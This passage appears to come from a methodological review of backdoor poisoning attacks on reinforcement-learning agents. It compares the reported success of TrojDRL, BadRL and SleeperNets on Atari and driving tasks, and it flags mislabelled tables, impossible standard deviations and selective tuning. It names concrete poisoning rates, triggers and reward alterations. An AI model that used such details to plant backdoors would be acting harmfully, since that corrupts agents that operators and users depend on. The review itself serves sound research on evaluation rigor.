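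| | Original, Kiourti and colleagues | Rerun, Cui and colleagues | Rerun, Rathbun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 99–100% | 26.78% | 98.5% ± 2.0% or 99.8% ± 0.1% |
| Variant | Targeted | Not stated | Targeted, weak (no control of actions) |
| Learning algorithm | Parallel advantage actor-critic | Not stated | PPO |
| Trigger | 3 by 3 grey square | Not stated | 6 by 6 checkerboard |
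| Steps poisoned | 0.025% | 0.003% | Budget of 0.03% |
| Altered rewards | ±1 | Not stated | ±1 or ±5 |
| Seeds | Not stated | 5, for the training curves | 3 |

(The middle column describes the conference version of the BadRL paper.)

Rathbun and colleagues changed the learning algorithm and the trigger, but their scores are close to the original ones. Unless the two changes cancelled out, neither matters much on Breakout. The size of the reward also matters little there, since raising it from 1 to 5 added only 1.3 points. In the later Q-Incept paper, the same group got 99.3% with five seeds, a poisoning rate of 0.1% and rewards kept within the game's normal range.

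Chance cannot explain the low score either. Cui and colleagues tested their TrojDRL agents every 10,000 training steps and listed results ranging from 15% to 42%. The highest average was 42.3%, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points over five seeds. Its 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of about 61%, far below 99%.

The most likely cause is the poisoning rate, which was about an eighth of the original. ASR can rise steeply with the amount of poisoning, as it did for SleeperNets on Highway Merge, so an eightfold difference could easily decide whether the attack succeeds. Breakout has four actions, so an agent choosing at random would score about 25%. The measured 26.78% is close to that, so these agents may not have learned the backdoor at all. Confirming that the poisoning rate is the cause would require running TrojDRL at both rates in the same code.

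A rerun of TrojDRL can also score differently because the text and pseudocode in Kiourti and colleagues' paper disagree. The text includes a −1 penalty for ignoring the trigger, but the pseudocode changes the reward only when the agent takes the target action. Code that followed the pseudocode would omit the penalty, and the original attack failed on Breakout without it. Cui and colleagues describe the penalty correctly, so this discrepancy probably doesn't explain their low score.

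Whether the attack needs a penalty at all seems to depend on the set-up. Breakout has no negative rewards, so the attacker in the Q-Incept paper's rerun of TrojDRL could not have used −1 without leaving the game's reward range. TrojDRL still scored 99.3%, though the rerun used PPO and four times the original poisoning rate.

### Six results on Q\*bert

TrojDRL's scores also vary widely on Q\*bert.

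| Experiment | Steps poisoned | Altered rewards | TrojDRL's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Kiourti and colleagues | 0.025% | ±1 | 99–100% |
| BadRL paper, Cui and colleagues | 0.002% | Not stated | 35.3% |
| SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues | Up to 0.03% | ±1 | 88.2% ± 6.3% |
| SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues | Up to 0.03% | ±5 | 98.4% ± 0.5% |
| Q-Incept paper | 0.3% | Within the range seen in clean play | 22.5% ± 20.7% |
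| Daze paper | 0.3% | Unrestricted | 88.2% ± 6.3% |

The lowest score comes from one of the two experiments with the most poisoning, probably because the limit on rewards outweighed the extra poisoning. A reader who saw only the poisoning rates would expect a high score there.

The Daze paper's figure is identical to the first SleeperNets figure, so it may not be an independent replication.

### Two attacks called BadRL-M

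BadRL had an ASR of 100% on Q\*bert in its own paper. In the SleeperNets paper, a version called "BadRL-M" scored 47.2% with altered rewards of ±5 and 15.1% with ±1. Q\*bert has six actions, so the lower score is about what random choice would give.

Cui and colleagues also tested "BadRL-M", which they define as their strongest attack without trigger tuning, so it still overrides the agent's actions during training. Rathbun and colleagues define BadRL-M only by its hand-made trigger and do not state whether it overrides actions. They probably removed that ability, because they chose both baselines to match SleeperNets' less invasive attacker, and their table of attacks lists control of actions as optional for BadRL. If so, the two papers use the same name for different attacks. Cui and colleagues found that trigger tuning and overriding actions both help, so removing both should lower the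 score.

The two papers also test different observations. Cui and colleagues measure how often the agent takes the target action on the observations their attacker chooses to trigger, which on Q\*bert were 0.99% of the total. The attacker adds the trigger only in states where a well-trained agent would take one particular action and the target action would do unusually high damage. Rathbun and colleagues average over every observation in a clean episode, so an agent that took the target action only in those high-damage states would score much lower on their test.

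Both tests are reasonable. The first measures whether the attack works as its designers would use it, and the second measures whether an attacker could use the trigger at any moment. The drop from 100% to 47% does not show that BadRL failed to replicate, because Rathbun and colleagues tested a different attack on different states. They also used a budget fifteen times the rate Cui and colleagues report, so the drop is harder to attribute to any one change.

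### Baselines with features removed

Rathbun and colleagues give good reasons for simplifying the baselines. They wanted to compare how the attacks alter rewards, and that comparison would be unclear if one attacker could also override actions. Trigger tuning can be added to any attack, so including it would show little about BadRL's other methods. Trigger tuning also needs more access than SleeperNets does.

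This comparison supports the claim that SleeperNets does better than rivals with similar access. It is weaker support for the broader claim that SleeperNets outperforms the state of the art, since an attacker with more access would use it. Testing each baseline in both its full and reduced forms would address both claims.

Even with equal access, the attacks differ in more than one way. SleeperNets can subtract an estimate of later rewards, which TrojDRL cannot do. Rathbun and colleagues ran SleeperNets with this subtraction switched off, and the table in their appendix allows a closer comparison, with the same poisoning budget and the same reward constant (the size of the bonus or penalty) for both attacks.

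| Task | Reward constant | SleeperNets without the subtraction | TrojDRL (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 5 | 100% ± 0.0% | 99.8% ± 0.1% |
| Q\*bert | 5 | 100% ± 0.0% | 98.4% ± 0.6% |
| Car Racing | 10 | 22.3% ± 4.7% | 73.0% ± 46.7% |
| Highway Merge | 40 | 100% ± 0.0% | 57.2% ± 29.0% |
| Safety Car | 1 | 100% ± 0.0% | 86.7% ± 3.3% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.1 | 99.9% ± 0.2% | 97.5% ± 0.6% |

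SleeperNets keeps a large lead on Highway Merge but falls behind on Car Racing. One of TrojDRL's three Car Racing runs apparently failed, so the reversal could be due to chance. With the subtraction fully on, SleeperNets scored 100% on Car Racing at the same reward constant. This is good evidence that the subtraction matters there, which the main comparison alone was not enough to establish.

Even this comparison is not perfectly matched. With the subtraction off, the attacker in the published SleeperNets algorithm still adjusts the reward on the step before each trigger, so the total alteration differs even though the altered rewards on the triggered steps are equal.

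### The best of several settings

Rathbun and colleagues tried SleeperNets at six settings per task and each baseline at two, then reported the best result for each. Trying more settings gives an attack more chances to score well by luck. Suppose two attacks are equally good at every setting, with a true average ASR of 50% and a standard deviation of 40 points between seeds. An average over three seeds then has a standard error of about 23 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of two such averages will average about 63% and the best of six about 79%. The attack tried at six settings would appear 16 points better only because it was tried at more settings.

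This effect is small for ASR in environments where SleeperNets scored 100% at all six settings, such as Breakout and Safety Car. It matters more for clean return. On Safety Car, SleeperNets' clean return ratio ranged from 73.6% to 96.5% across the six settings, and the main comparison lists the highest. The best ratio was 81.3% for TrojDRL and 83.6% for BadRL-M.

| Clean return ratio on Safety Car | SleeperNets | TrojDRL (weak) | BadRL-M |
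|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting | 96.5% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Average over all settings tried | 84.4% | 79.8% | 81.2% |

Averaging over the settings reduces SleeperNets' lead over BadRL-M from 13 points to 3, and the standard deviations are between 25 and 51 points. The data therefore do not show that SleeperNets preserves driving skill better on this task.

But giving every attack identical settings would also be unfair, because SleeperNets has an extra parameter, the weight on the subtraction, and an attack with more parameters needs more tuning. Rathbun and colleagues also chose the range of rewards to suit the baselines. The lower value was the smallest at which TrojDRL and BadRL had some success, and the higher was the largest that did not significantly damage clean return.

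A fairer procedure would be to give each attack the same number of tuning runs, choose one setting per attack, and then train new agents with new seeds. The published score would come only from the new agents, so lucky tuning runs would not inflate it.

### Three to five seeds

Using too few random seeds is a known problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) trained ten agents with identical settings but different random seeds, then split them into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed enough to look like the results of two different algorithms.

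An ASR of 100% in every run looks safer because there is no variation. But if a backdoor either works or fails in each run, and it worked in all $n$ runs, the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability is

$$p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n}.$$

If every run succeeds, the 95% lower confidence bound on an attack's success rate is 37% with three runs and 55% with five. So an attack that fails nearly half the time could still plausibly succeed in all five runs. SleeperNets succeeded in all 18 runs across its six tasks, which raises the bound to about 85% if we treat the tasks as interchangeable. That bound is optimistic because the runs used selected settings. Showing a success rate of at least 95% with the same confidence would take 59 runs without a failure.

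*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends confidence intervals obtained by resampling the runs, graphs of the share of runs that exceed each score, and the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results before averaging. The first two would suit backdoor research well, but the interquartile mean would not, because it can hide failed attacks. If four runs score 100%, 100%, 100% and 0%, the ordinary mean is 75%, but the interquartile mean is 100%.

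### Errors in the published tables

In the appendix to the SleeperNets preprint, Rathbun and colleagues include a table comparing all three attacks on Highway Merge at different poisoning budgets. Its rows for TrojDRL and BadRL-M appear to be swapped. At a budget of 0.5% and a reward constant of 40, it lists 0.2% for TrojDRL and 57.2% for BadRL-M. The table beside it lists the same two scores the other way round for the same setting, with the same standard deviations.

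The main text agrees with the second table. It describes TrojDRL as the only baseline to exceed 90%, with a 2.5% budget and an 11% loss of clean return, but those numbers are in the row labelled BadRL-M. Rathbun and colleagues make the same claims about TrojDRL in the main text of the NeurIPS version, so a mislabelled table is much more likely than a mistaken conclusion. A reader who trusted the labels would credit the wrong attack with most of the success.

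Reversing the rows leaves one smaller conflict. According to the text, BadRL-M exceeds 1% only at a budget of 5%, but its value in the corrected row is 10.9% at a budget of 2.5%.

Some standard deviations cannot be right either. If $n$ runs have scores that are never negative and average $\bar x$, their standard deviation can be at most

$$\sigma_{\max}=\sqrt n\,\bar x,$$

which happens when one run has the whole total and the others score zero. For TrojDRL on Highway Merge at a reward constant of 30, both the preprint and the NeurIPS version list an ASR of 17.3% ± 51.5%. With three runs, the deviation could be at most 30 points. No number of runs would make 51.5 possible, since each score also has to stay below 100%. Another table in the preprint gives 30.6% ± 24.0% for the same setting.

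These errors don't affect the main result, that SleeperNets scored far higher than TrojDRL on Highway Merge, but they make any calculation that uses the standard deviations uncertain. Publishing the score of every run would have made the errors easy to correct.

### Games and budgets that hide differences

Rathbun and colleagues found Breakout and Q\*bert highly susceptible to backdoors, so they focused on four other tasks, where a better attack can show a larger improvement.

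The choice of poisoning budget can also hide differences between attacks. The table shows the results on Highway Merge with the swapped rows corrected.

| Poisoning budget | SleeperNets, ASR | TrojDRL (weak), ASR | SleeperNets' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.7% | −3.6 points |
| 0.25% | 95.1% | 5.0% | 90.1 points |
| 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 42.8 points |
| 1% | 100% | 73.0% | 27.0 points |
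| 2.5% | 100% | 92.1% | 7.9 points |
| 5% | 99.9% | 83.9% | 16.0 points |

SleeperNets would rank first both in a paper that tested only 0.25% and in one that tested only 2.5%, but its lead would look enormous in one and modest in the other. At 0.1%, both attacks fail, so their order means little.

The target action also affects how hard the attack is. Rathbun and colleagues chose actions that could do serious damage in the wrong state, such as merging right on Highway Merge. In Breakout, they chose "move right" because they considered all movements equally likely to do harm. Cui and colleagues pick the target action to lower the agent's return, taking into account how similar the actions are in meaning. Scores for the same game can therefore refer to backdoors of unequal difficulty. Testing several target actions per game would show how much the choice matters.

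Papers may also use different versions of the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) recommended "sticky actions" for Atari, where a quarter of the time the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it just chose. The versions of Breakout and Q\*bert used for SleeperNets do not use sticky actions. Sticky actions would not directly change an ASR measured from the policy, but they could change how much harm a trigger does when the agent responds with the target action, because the game would not always carry out that action.

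### Whether a shared benchmark exists

Research on image classifiers had similar problems. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) tested published poisoning and backdoor attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on details of the test, such as whether the victim used data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images). Wu and colleagues (2022) ran eight attacks against nine defences at five poisoning rates in *BackdoorBench*.

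As of October 2026, there appears to be no shared benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement-learning agents. Each research group chooses its own tasks, triggers and budgets. The plasticity study by Ma and colleagues comes closest, with four attacks and 47 backdoor tasks, but it uses only PPO and includes no Atari games. The TrojAI challenges run by NIST, the US standards agency, have included reinforcement-learning agents, but they rank backdoor detection methods rather than attacks.

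A benchmark would need separate categories for different levels of access. An attacker who can only modify a simulator should not compete with one who can rewrite the training data. Each category could still allow every technique that its level of access permits, so researchers could compare attacks fairly without removing features from them. The benchmark should also fix several poisoning budgets to prevent researchers from choosing the one that favours their own attack.

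### A minimum reporting list

Much of the confusion would disappear if papers reported the same basic details for every attack they test, including reruns of earlier attacks. The table lists these details and gives their values for one result, Rathbun and colleagues' test of the weak version of TrojDRL on Car Racing.

| What to report | TrojDRL (weak) on Car Racing |
|---|---|
| Changes from the original attack | No control of actions; larger rewards; new trigger |
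| Victim's algorithm and training length | PPO from the CleanRL library; length not stated |
| Exact version of the task | CarRacing-v2, with a fixed list of actions |
| Trigger | 6 by 6 checkerboard on all four stacked frames |
| Target action, and how often a normal agent takes it under the trigger | Turn right; rate not reported |
| Poisoning budget and number of steps altered | 0.5%; number not stated |
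| Altered rewards | +10 or −10 |
| Settings tried, and how the researchers chose one | Two reward sizes; the better result |
| Observations used for ASR, and sampled or greedy actions | Every observation in a clean episode; average probability of the target action |
| ASR of each run | Three runs, not listed; average 73.0%, standard deviation 46.7 points |
| Clean return of each run | Not listed; average 26.6% of normal |
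| Return of normal and backdoored agents with the trigger | Not reported |
| ASR after further clean training | Not reported |

The results for each run matter most here, because they would show whether any agent both drove well and responded to the trigger, but they aren't listed. The ASR figures suggest that the backdoor failed in one of the three agents. For clean return, the appendix gives a standard deviation of 62.2 points, which fits one run at about 98% of normal and two slightly below zero (Car Racing scores can be negative). If the agent that drove well was also the one that ignored the trigger, the attack never produced a working agent with a working backdoor. The main table instead gives a standard deviation of 26.1 points, which would mean that no run exceeded about 57% of the normal return.
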